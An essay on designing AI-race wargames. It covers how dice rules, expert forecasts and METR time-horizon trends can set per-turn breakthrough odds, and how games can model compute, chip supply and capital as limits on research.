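Open-ended dice allow much larger results. A player who rolls a 6 rolls again and adds the new number, and continues for as long as 6s appear. The average rises only to 4.2, but there is a one in 36 chance of a total of 13 or more, over three times the average, and a one in 216 chance of 19 or more. The umpire should use a single open-ended die for the size of the advance. If a team adds ten together, high and low results offset one another too, and the chance of at least doubling the average falls from 11 per cent to well below 1 per cent.

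A separate table for rare events gives the designer more control, because the frequency of jumps no longer depends on ordinary research rolls. The umpire might roll two dice each turn and announce a jump on a double six. One roll per turn for the whole world produces at least one jump in 16 per cent of six-turn games. If each of four teams rolls, the figure rises to 49 per cent, so the designer should work out the odds for a whole game before setting them for a turn. Players will also look for extra rolls. If every project gets one, a team with six units can start six small projects and raise its chance of a jump in that turn from 3 to 16 per cent. Allowing only one roll per team removes the incentive to split units this way.

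One roll can also determine whether an advance happens and how large it is. In the GMT tables, a result of 9 for jets allows one jet unit, and 12 or more allows four with a longer range. For uranium separation, a result of 8 provides material for a first bomb after three turns and for another every four turns thereafter. A result of 12 or more provides material for the first bomb immediately and for another every two turns. These tables are easy to explain and limit the damage from a lucky roll, but no roll can produce a larger jump than the designer wrote in the last row.

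*Research System Total Overhaul*, a fan proposal for the Global 1940 edition of Axis & Allies, uses the number of successful dice instead. Each die has an even chance of success, and four successes unlock the atomic bomb. A player with four dice has a 6 per cent chance, which the proposal calls a "miracle", while a player with six has a 34 per cent chance. This method makes the biggest advances rare for small programmes and fairly ordinary for large ones. That may be right for advances that depend mainly on scale, but it is wrong for an unexpected idea that a small team could have had.

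### Opposed rolls and secret rolls

In an opposed roll, two sides roll and the one with more successes wins. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of a US government that tries to nationalise an AI company. The facilitator may call for an opposed roll of soft power to represent the company's legal challenge. Opposed rolls also suit theft and sabotage well. They are a poor fit for research, because a rival's effort does not make a scientific problem harder.

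The rule for ties greatly affects an attacker's chance of success. If each side rolls three dice and counts 5s and 6s, they tie 34 per cent of the time. The attacker succeeds 33 per cent of the time if ties go to the defender, but 67 per cent if the attacker wins them. Giving the attacker two extra dice instead of ties would raise the chance from 33 per cent to only 55 per cent.

When a team in Intelligence Rising does research in secret, the facilitator resolves it privately. An umpire can go further and hide the dice from the team doing the research, which allows the game to include projects that can never succeed. Suppose a project has an even chance of being impossible, and a team puts three dice on it each turn, needing one success. After one failed turn, the chance that the project is impossible rises to 77 per cent, and after two it is 92 per cent. The team has to decide when to give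 up without knowing whether the project is impossible or it has just been unlucky. If the team could see the dice, a 6 followed by no result would reveal that the project was impossible.

### What dice do for the umpire

When rolls are hidden, players can't check them, and dice lose one of their main advantages. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that organisers sometimes appoint a white cell to prevent scepticism, "either voiced or unspoken", about the facilitator. Rolling a die in front of everyone offers some of the same protection without a white cell. An umpire can more easily tell the player acting as head of state that a project has failed if the whole table saw three low numbers.

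The protection is only partial because the umpire still decides how many dice to roll and what counts as success. A biased umpire can influence the outcome as much by setting the target as by ruling on it directly. Announcing the number of dice and the target before rolling helps, as does letting players object then, while nobody knows who will benefit.

Dice also make players experience uncertainty that they might otherwise only acknowledge. A team with an 87 per cent chance of success tends to plan as if it will succeed, but about one time in eight it fails and has to explain why to its allies. Intelligence Rising's facilitators wrote that running the games had made the uncertainty about AI "more visceral" for them. They compared the die to the Cold War near misses in which individual decisions by two Soviet officers, Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, probably prevented nuclear conflict.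 The facilitators had watched dozens of endings, so their experience is weaker evidence of what someone learns from playing once.

The main objection is false precision. The 87 per cent for five dice depends on the decision to count 5s and 6s, but because the formula is exact, the figure is easy to mistake for an estimate. If only 6s count, it is 60 per cent, and if 4s count as well, it is 97. Unless the designer has derived the target from forecasts or past progress, players can't learn anything about AI research from these figures.

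### When one roll decides the ending

The objection is most serious at the end of a game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that most races ended with rushed negotiations or conflict, and that in virtually all these cases humanity's survival was "left to the roll of dice". Even when the teams had agreed to slow down until they could verify that a system was safe, and all of them kept the agreement, a final roll was typically still necessary. The facilitators say everyone should find leaving humanity's survival to dice unacceptable. They mean this as a warning about the real world, and rolling a die makes it memorable, but using one to adjudicate a game causes several problems.

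Each team that deploys radically transformative AI makes its own safety roll, and one unsafe system is enough to spoil the ending. The designers have not published the odds, but if each system had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, two systems would both be safe 64 per cent of the time, and three would all be safe only 51 per cent of the time. A team that considers only its own 80 per cent will underestimate how much its decision to deploy adds to the danger.

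A single roll is also weak evidence of how well the teams played. A team that spent half the game on safety may still lose while a reckless one survives, and players may remember the result better than the odds. Comparing policies by their endings would take many games. If careful teams have an 80 per cent chance of a safe ending and careless ones 60 per cent, a researcher would need about 80 games of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The 43 recorded games of Intelligence Rising fall well short of that. The umpire can avoid most of this problem by writing down the odds each team has earned before anybody rolls, and basing the debrief on those.

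A game designer can also make the breakthrough less decisive. In *Research System Total Overhaul*, an atomic bomb takes two turns to build after a player unlocks it. The system's designer thinks the first country to unlock the bomb could easily lose the war because of what it did not buy while paying for research. An AI game could similarly separate discovering a powerful system from deploying it, so that a lucky roll starts a crisis that the other players can still affect.

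GMT Games' rule for the plutonium bomb would suit an AI safety roll. When a bomb first becomes available, it detonates only on a 6. The roll improves by one for each turn and each failed detonation, and if the player tests a bomb, later ones need no roll. An AI team could likewise spend a turn testing its system and learn the result of the safety roll before deploying it. Chance would still determine whether the system was safe, but the players would have to decide how to respond to a bad result. The test would have to be available before the final turn.

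## Setting the odds from forecasts and past progress

Forecasters usually give the chance that something will happen by a certain date, but an umpire needs the per-turn hazard, which is the chance that it will happen this turn if it has not happened yet.

Suppose a designer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a breakthrough within four turns. The chance of four failures in a row must then also be 50 per cent, so the chance of failure on each turn is 0.5^(1/4), or 84.1 per cent, and the hazard is 15.9 per cent per turn. Dividing 50 by four gives 12.5 per cent per turn, which is too low. It produces a breakthrough in only 41 per cent of games, because some of the later successes fall in games that have already had one.

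Rolling one die each turn and needing a 6 gives close to an even chance of success over four turns, at 52 per cent. If a 5 or 6 succeeds, as in Intelligence Rising, the chance rises to 80 per cent. If four teams each roll that die every turn, the chance that at least one succeeds is 80 per cent in the first turn and 99.8 per cent by the end of the fourth. A designer who doesn't calculate these cumulative odds can think a breakthrough has an even chance when it is practically certain.

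### Hazards that rise over time

With a constant hazard, the first turn is the likeliest time for the breakthrough. Many forecasters expect it to come later, as compute, money and AI help with research build up. If F(t) is the forecast chance that the event has happened by the end of turn t, the hazard for that turn is

h(t) = (F(t) − F(t−1)) / (1 − F(t−1))

If a forecast puts the chance of a breakthrough at 5, 15, 30 and 50 per cent by the end of turns one to four, the hazards for those turns are 5, 10.5, 17.6 and 28.6 per cent. The table compares the chance of a breakthrough by the end of each turn under three rules.

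| End of turn | Constant 15.9% hazard | Rising hazard | One die, 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 5% | 33% |
| 2 | 29% | 15% | 56% |
| 3 | 41% | 30% | 70% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 80% |

On a research track, the hazard (the chance of finishing in a given turn if the team hasn't already finished) rises even when the odds of gaining each level stay the same. If a team needs four levels and can gain at most one per turn, a 44 per cent chance of gaining a level each turn gives it an even chance of finishing within eight turns. The hazard is zero for the first three turns, then climbs from 4 per cent in the fourth to 20 per cent in the eighth.

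Published forecasts rarely give a figure for every turn. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large survey of AI researchers, each respondent gives three years, each paired with a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts then fit a curve to each response and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. A designer can more crudely assume a constant hazard between the published points, meaning that an event that has not yet happened has the same chance of happening each year.

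The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys specialists about once a month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, an AI had to outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median forecast was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

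Those dates assume that AGI arrives, so the designer has to multiply their probabilities by 0.8. The chance that AGI has arrived is then roughly 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. With two-year turns, the chance that it arrives in a given turn, if it hasn't already, is about 3.4 per cent until 2039 and a little over 5 per cent after that. AGI would arrive in about 16 per cent of games that ran for ten years from 2026.

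### Letting players change the odds

A fixed hazard leaves players with no reason to invest. The designer can let investment matter and still keep the forecast by deciding what level of investment the forecast assumes. Let h be the forecast hazard for the whole world and R the number of research units that the designer expects all teams together to commit in a turn. A team that commits r units then has a chance of success of

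1 − (1 − h)^(r/R)

If the hazard is 15.9 per cent per turn and the teams are expected to commit 12 units between them, a team that commits six has an 8.3 per cent chance of success and a team that commits three has a 4.2 per cent chance. If one team commits six and two others commit three each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 15.9 per cent, however they divide the 12 units. Doubling the total from 12 to 24 raises the chance over four turns from 50 to 75 per cent, and halving it from 12 to six lowers the chance to 29 per cent. Players can therefore see the effect of a treaty to slow down, and the designer can defend it. An umpire can roll these odds with percentile dice.

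The designer should take the expected number of units from test games, because players may commit far more to research than the designer imagined. An early breakthrough is fair if they do so because they are racing, but the designer should raise R if they do so because they have nothing else to buy in the game.

### How well the expert panels have done

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel that began with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. The organisers compare these experts with superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions, and also survey the public.

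LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics of which people had solved one. The median expert gave AI a 10 per cent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve another by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. AI solved one in September 2026, about a year after the survey closed. This alone does not show that the panel was badly calibrated, because an event with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports a forecast from another survey that was much further out. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of that kind.

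Panelists with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that a solution was close. Those with low forecasts tended to ignore or dismiss it, and many pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Some also noted that nobody can receive the prize until at least two years after publication. Their low forecasts therefore partly reflected the prize rules, which have no bearing on when a team in a game should get the capability.

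The panel's forecast for AI's performance on long software tasks went out of date even faster. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to predict the length of the longest tasks that any AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take people. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

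The experts' answers also did not fit together well. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December implies doubling about every seven months, a pace that would bring eight-hour tasks by late 2027. When asked directly about eight-hour tasks, the median expert said 2030. Group medians need not be consistent, but AI will advance much faster in a game based on the first forecast than in one based on the second.

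Todd scored a wider set of forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd had expected more progress than most, predicting that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had solved 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and the progress they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18.

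The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, had produced the same kind of error. The recent misses may share a cause, however. Todd says a big reason for predicting progress that was too slow was uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster pace seen since 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts often assumed a pace between the old and new ones, but the faster pace continued. If other forecasters hedged in the same way, their low forecasts for mathematics, coding and revenue amount to one large error rather than several small ones, and a designer has less reason to shift every date by a fixed amount.

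Forecasters have also started to correct themselves slightly. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the LEAP experts' average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale that ranks technologies by importance, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. A designer who adjusts the newest forecasts toward faster progress to make up for old errors therefore risks counting part of the correction twice.

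Capability and its effects on society need separate tables. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster compared capabilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because companies have to deal with regulation city by city. In a game, a team could have a highly capable system for several turns before the economy changed much.

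### Check the question and the panel

A percentage in a forecasting report may not be the probability of an event. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to how the institute presented a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress in 2030. A person could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23 per cent of a mixed panel to call it rapid. The institute later changed the report's wording. A designer who had turned the 23 per cent into a hazard would have treated an expected share of panelists as the probability of rapid progress.

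Two questions on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, can mislead in similar ways. In late 2025, the 230 forecasters on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) put the chance at 38 per cent, but their forecast doesn't indicate when that would happen. *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024) asked for a date, and the median answer was December 2035. But it required a peer-reviewed publication, and only 17 people had answered.

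The choice of panel can matter more than the definition. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half the people in one forecasting survey expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. That is a harder standard than LEAP's, because it seems to include physical work, yet their median date was 20 years earlier than the LEAP experts'. Most of the survey's respondents had worked in or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. They may turn out to be right, but a designer should know whose forecasts the game's odds are based on.

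### Using task time horizons

Trend measures avoid some of these problems because they start from what AI systems have done. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, gives models tasks that people have also completed and rates each task's difficulty by how long people took. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it triples in a six-month turn and grows tenfold in a year.

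A designer can use this to estimate when AI will reach each level of a research track. Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year takes 5.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI gets there in 20 months, during the fourth six-month turn. At the seven-month pace implied by the LEAP experts' forecast for 2026, it gets there in 40 months, during the seventh turn. The designer could treat those turns as the early and late quartiles for the level and calculate hazards from them.

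However, levels set at equal multiples of task length are not equally hard to reach. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to regular, which helps a game that starts in late 2026, but nobody yet knows whether it stays regular for tasks of several months.

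Time horizons are also weak evidence of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The trend is thus a good basis for a level such as "completes a month of programming unaided" but a poor one for "replaces the research director".

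### Prediction platforms and AI forecasters

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. Because AI breakthroughs are also highly consequential, a designer should not assume that forecasts about them are as reliable as forecasts in general.

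AI systems now offer a cheaper source of odds. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual ranking. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so a designer who wants AI forecasts should pick a few systems with good records instead of averaging all of them.

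The contest used short-term questions about ordinary events. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives as a typical example how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Skill at such questions may not carry over to predicting when AGI will arrive. Umpires also need conditional forecasts, such as how much longer a project will take if a government cuts off its supply of chips. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. For now, a designer might get the baseline date from AI forecasters and use explicit rules for the effects of players' actions.

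### When the experts disagree

None of these sources will give a designer a date that most specialists accept. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published two pieces in November 2026 that show how wide the disagreement is. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away.

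Patel's main reason is that AI has become extraordinarily good at well-defined mathematical problems, and that much AI research is similar work whose results a laboratory can check by experiment. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that we have very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields of mathematics. Patel answered that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without being able to do either. That is a good reply about solving problems, but METR's failed test designs suggest that parts of AI research still depend on the ability to ask good questions.

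In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50 per cent. With six-month turns starting in January 2027, these are hazards of 5.4 per cent and at least 15.9 per cent per turn. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which on its own would give a hazard of 2.4 per cent. He told Patel in an earlier interview that AGI was about three decades away, and has since changed his forecast. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a faster forecast from Christiano, an alignment researcher, who sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

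The simplest response is to combine the forecasts into a single consensus table. Averaging Erdil's 20 per cent and Kokotajlo's 50 per cent gives 35 per cent over four turns, or a hazard of 10.2 per cent per turn. This works well enough in a short teaching game with one decisive breakthrough, but it distorts a game with a series of advances. Suppose half the experts think a team has an 80 per cent chance of gaining a level each turn, and the other half think it has a 20 per cent chance. If the table uses the average of 50 per cent, a team gains all four levels in four turns only 6 per cent of the time. The most common result is a gain of exactly two levels, which happens 38 per cent of the time, although both groups of experts would put its chance at 15 per cent.

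To preserve the disagreement, the designer can prepare one table for a fast world and another for a slow world, assign each a probability, and secretly draw one before the game. In the example, the team then gains all four levels 21 per cent of the time and none another 21 per cent. Players have to plan without knowing which world they are in, but they can learn from events. A team that succeeds in both of its first two turns can be 94 per cent confident that it is in the fast world.

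The draw works best if it settles the question that the experts dispute, which Erdil identified as whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research for a long time with a fixed supply of chips. A designer could write "yes" on one card and "no" on another and attach a different set of rules to each, perhaps from a takeoff model. The umpire should show the card in the debrief, along with the odds of drawing it. Otherwise players may leave thinking the organisers expected the future they happened to get.

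Separate runs suit a sponsor who wants to test a policy. The sponsor can try the same policy in the fast world in some sessions and in the slow world in others. If it does well in both, the sponsor doesn't need to settle which experts are right. Gruetzemacher and colleagues similarly concluded from their own games that policymakers should look for proposals that hold up across a wide range of events and trajectories. The drawback is that separate runs take many sessions.

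Any of these tables can go out of date within months. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50 per cent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all the AI Futures Project's forecasters now thought such a researcher would probably arrive in 2027, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. For a game starting in January 2027, that change raises the hazard per six-month turn from 16 per cent to at least 29 per cent. Designers should date their odds and check them before each session.

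### Changing the odds on purpose

A designer may have good reasons not to use the best forecast. If the odds were set from the LEAP experts' dates, five out of six ten-year games would end without AGI, which is a problem if the participants came to practise dealing with it. Intelligence Rising's designers chose a fast pace partly for reasons like this.

One solution is to make arrival certain but keep its timing uncertain. The designer divides the forecast chance of arrival in each turn by the chance of arrival at any time in the game. For five two-year turns on the LEAP dates, this gives hazards of about 21, 26, 34, 51 and 100 per cent. The game then explores what happens if AGI arrives within ten years, without estimating how likely that is. Players should not know that AGI is certain to arrive by the last turn, or they will prepare for it. The designer could also open the game in a later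 year and describe the earlier progress in the briefing.

Facilitators should tell players at the start that the game's pace differs from the forecast, and give the figures in the debrief. One sentence is enough: "AGI was certain to arrive in this game, but the expert forecast we started from gives it about a 16 per cent chance in ten years." If facilitators say only that the timeline is "compressed", players can't tell whether the designers doubled the odds or multiplied them by six.

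### Simulating the rules

The formulas above assume simple rules, but most games have bonuses, several teams and players who change their minds. A team that rolls three dice each turn, and needs at least one 5 or 6 to gain a level, has a 25 per cent chance of gaining four levels in four turns. If every success also adds a research unit, as the General Language Model card does in Intelligence Rising, the chance rises to 45 per cent. With two such teams, the chance that at least one gains all four levels is 69 per cent, nearly triple the original figure.

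A designer can catch this by writing the research rules as a short computer program and running it 10,000 times. The designer should try several assumptions about how teams spend: everyone races, everyone divides their units evenly, or everyone follows the pattern from the test games. The program records the turn in which the breakthrough arrives in each run, if it does. The designer then compares the forecast with the share of runs that produced a breakthrough by each turn. With 10,000 runs, chance should shift a result near 50 per cent by no more than about one percentage point, so any larger gap comes from the rules.

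If breakthroughs consistently come too early, the designer can raise the target on the dice or the expected number of units. If the median is right but almost every breakthrough comes within a turn or two of it, the rules are averaging out the uncertainty, and drawing a hidden world will spread the dates. If the forecast gives some chance of a breakthrough before a team could finish the track, changing the dice won't help, and the designer has to remove a level or let teams gain more than one in a turn.

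## Compute, chips and capital as limits on research

Research units determine a team's odds, so a designer also has to decide what a unit represents and how teams gain and lose them. A real AI laboratory needs researchers, data, compute, electricity and money, and a shortage of one can leave the others idle. A game can combine all five in one score or track some separately.

### From talent to a compute rule

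Intelligence Rising began with one score, talent, and the introductory slides still describe its units as researchers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that in the online version the score became "AI R&D capacity", which covered researchers, data and compute together. To raise it, Alphabet's players opened research hubs in Europe and Africa, the US government gave AI researchers more visas, China invested in chip manufacturing, and Tencent recruited through its video games.

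A pooled score is quick to use because the umpire only has to decide whether a plan earns another unit. But it makes a scholarship programme interchangeable with a chip factory, and it makes supply shocks hard to adjudicate. A blockade stops chip deliveries but leaves a company's researchers in place, so an umpire with a single score to reduce has to guess how much of it came from chips.

Facilitators often had to make that guess, because compute became highly contentious in most games. In about a third of the most recent games, it was the main reason for China's actions toward Taiwan, and the Chinese military seized the factories of TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips. The seizure set American and other Western companies back significantly, because they could then get chips only from plants elsewhere. China could gain compute if it managed to restart production. When China blockaded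 Taiwan's chip exports instead, AI research slowed in the United States, and the American response lowered global stability even if the two sides contained the escalation.

The facilitators concluded that such disruptions slow AI progress without stopping it. But they chose the size of each slowdown themselves, so this conclusion mostly reflects their own beliefs. They also suspect they were too lenient. Their games assumed that TSMC's plant in Arizona would start production in 2026 or 2027, but by the time they wrote the paper the date had slipped to 2028, and the plant would have far less capacity than those in Taiwan. The designers eventually added a separate rule for compute at a participant's request, but the paper does not explain how it works.

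### The Endgame

The Endgame, which D. Scott Phoenix tested in Berkeley in 2026, had no resource limits. About 40 players took the parts of AI companies, governments, investors and the public for three rounds. A game designer who took part criticised the game in *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*. OpenAI's players could release a new model just by declaring that they had, and China's players could launch a cyberattack the same way. Only the players' own restraint and the game master's discretion limited them, so they could not tell what was possible. The designer wondered whether a team could build chip factories in the Texas desert as its action, and whether it could do something else in the same turn.

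The designer proposes five resources for a new version:

- **Fabrication** is the capacity to make chips. It takes a lot of talent, capital and time to acquire, exists in only a few places at the start, and is devastating to lose.
- **Infrastructure** keeps fabrication and compute running.
- **Compute** has an upkeep cost. Every company needs a little each turn, and much more to train the newest models.
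- **Talent** is necessary for training models, at least at first.
- **Capital** buys the other resources and stakes in other teams.

The criticism is fair for a game about an AI race, since players can't learn how companies cope with a chip shortage if nobody ever runs short. But the designer had not yet tested the replacement, and acknowledges that Phoenix needed something people could learn very fast. Another player, who had also played an AI Futures wargame lasting more than six hours, thought they had perhaps learned about as much from The Endgame in an hour and a half. That is one person's impression, but resources probably matter less when players come to discuss the politics of AI than when they come to compare strategies.

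### How the inputs combine

Once a game tracks talent and compute separately, it needs a rule for turning them into research units. The simplest rule is to average the two, so plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other. At the other extreme, the team gets the smaller of the two numbers, so extra compute is useless without people to use it. A compromise is to multiply talent by compute and take the square root. The table shows how many research units a team with nine units of talent gets under each rule.

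| Compute | Average | Square root of the product | Smaller number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 5.2 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 18 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 9 |

If a blockade cuts the team's compute from nine to three, it loses a third of its research under the first rule and two thirds under the last. The average also lets a company with no chips carry on at half speed, which is unrealistic for training AI models. The square root is a reasonable default, but specialists disagree about how well talent can replace compute, including whether scarce compute would stop AI from improving itself. A designer can represent that disagreement by putting two of these rules on the hidden cards that separate a fast world from a slow one.

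Using the smaller number is easier to justify for chips and electricity, because chips can't run without power. A team with 12 units of chips and 8 of power has 8 units of compute until it adds more power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of the chips inside it, so a player who plans from the chips' rating alone will build about half the power supply needed.

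Data is easier to leave out. Training on a data set doesn't use it up, and several teams can hold copies, so the game can represent a valuable data set as a card that gives a bonus on certain projects.

### Stocks and flows

A game also needs to distinguish between the stock of existing compute and the flow of compute that factories add each month. Different attacks reduce each of them.

Suppose the world holds 100 units of compute and chip factories add five a month, an increase of 5 per cent. If missile strikes then destroy 80 units but spare the factories, the same five units are an increase of 25 per cent. Whoever controls the factories for the next four months will receive as much compute as survived the strikes, and the world will need 16 months to get back to 100.

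A blockade of the factories has a slower effect. If it cuts output from five units a month to one, the world has 106 units after six months instead of 130, or 18 per cent less. The existing data centres keep working. This supports the Intelligence Rising facilitators' view that supply disruptions slow AI without stopping it, provided nobody also destroys the stock.

One session of the AI Futures Project's exercise produced a case like the first. China's leaders were competent, very worried about AI, and determined to prevent both human extinction and American dominance. Play began about nine months before superintelligence was expected to arrive. Non-nuclear missile strikes on data centres then destroyed much of the world's compute. Taiwan was already the largest source of new chips, and it became more important because a month of its production was now a larger share of the compute that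 remained. An umpire who tracked only each company's current compute could have missed this.

A participant pointed out that the same thing could happen without an attack if somebody invented a much more efficient kind of AI that needed a new type of chip. Most existing chips would lose their value, and competition would shift to the factories able to make the new type. To allow for this, an umpire can mark compute tokens by chip generation and announce that a discovery works only on the latest generation.

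### Setting the starting numbers

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, publishes estimates that a designer can use to set starting stocks. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, comparing each chip's peak speed at a common kind of calculation with that of Nvidia's H100. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were running, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to operation.

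The difference of four million is therefore the last quarter's sales. Those chips added 25 per cent to the running stock when they came online, or about 8 per cent a month. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about six in 2023. If the running stock at the end of 2025 is 100 units, additions that keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year bring it to about 245 a year later, while constant additions bring it to 200. With six-month turns, the umpire should multiply the number of new units by about 1.6 each turn.

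How much compute an attack can destroy depends on where the compute is. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. To destroy 80 of the world's 100 units, an attacker would have to hit every American data centre and several elsewhere. Destroying half the American share would leave 64 units, and a month's output of eight units would then add 12.5 per cent to the total instead of 8 per cent. Taiwan would still become more important, but by much less than if 80 units were destroyed.

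Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates individual companies' compute for December 2025. If one token represents 200,000 H100-equivalents, OpenAI starts with nine, Google DeepMind with eight, Anthropic with six, Meta's superintelligence laboratory with five and SpaceXAI with three. The whole world has 80, which leaves 49 outside these five laboratories. Many games omit that remainder, but a government could requisition it for a national project or a company could try to rent it.

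These estimates are uncertain enough to change which lab is ahead. DeepMind's range is about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or 5 to 13 tokens. The estimates also go out of date quickly, since OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. For a game set in 2027, the designer needs newer figures or at least a larger total.

### Delays and debts

Buying compute should take time. Epoch AI counts chips once they are ready to install, and they may come online later. Each team's sheet could show this delay as a row of boxes. New tokens start in a box that depends on what the team bought, move one box each turn, and join the team's stock when they reach the end. Rented chips already running can arrive immediately, chips for an existing data centre might take one three-month turn, and a new data centre might take several.

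A new chip factory may take longer to build than the period the game covers. Contrary Research runs a game of six rounds covering two years, and its sample orders include spending $15 billion on domestic chip factories with faster permits. TSMC's Arizona plant was delayed when it was already under way, so an umpire should probably give that team no extra chips before the game ends. Players can still bargain over the factory, protect it or attack it.

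Money needs its own rule because companies commit it long before they know whether their research will succeed. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Like Anthropic, it rents nearly all of its hardware from cloud companies. A game can represent this with contracts that give a team a set number of tokens and require it to pay for them every turn for, say, four turns. If the team can't pay, it has to give up the tokens, sell part of the company or ask a government for help. A failed research roll is then much more serious for a company that has borrowed heavily. Companies can also rent capacity from rivals, as Anthropic and Google now do from SpaceX.

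Teams will sometimes want more compute than there is. *AGI multi agent alignment simulation*, a project in which language models play the AI companies that made them, has a rule for this. Each country has a pool of compute that grows every year, and companies can use an action to make it grow faster. Up to half of the American pool and 80 per cent of the Chinese pool can go to AI. If companies ask for more than is available, each gets the same fraction of its request. A disrupted supply chain raises the price of compute.

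The proportional rule is easy to apply but encourages companies to exaggerate their requests. If three companies ask for 30, 20 and 10 units and only 40 are available, they get 20, 13 and 7. If the first asks for 60 instead, it gets 27 and the others get less. A sealed auction would avoid this, because each company would have to pay what it bid. The simulation also leaves research off its list of actions, so it shows how an umpire can keep track of compute but not how much progress the compute should produce.

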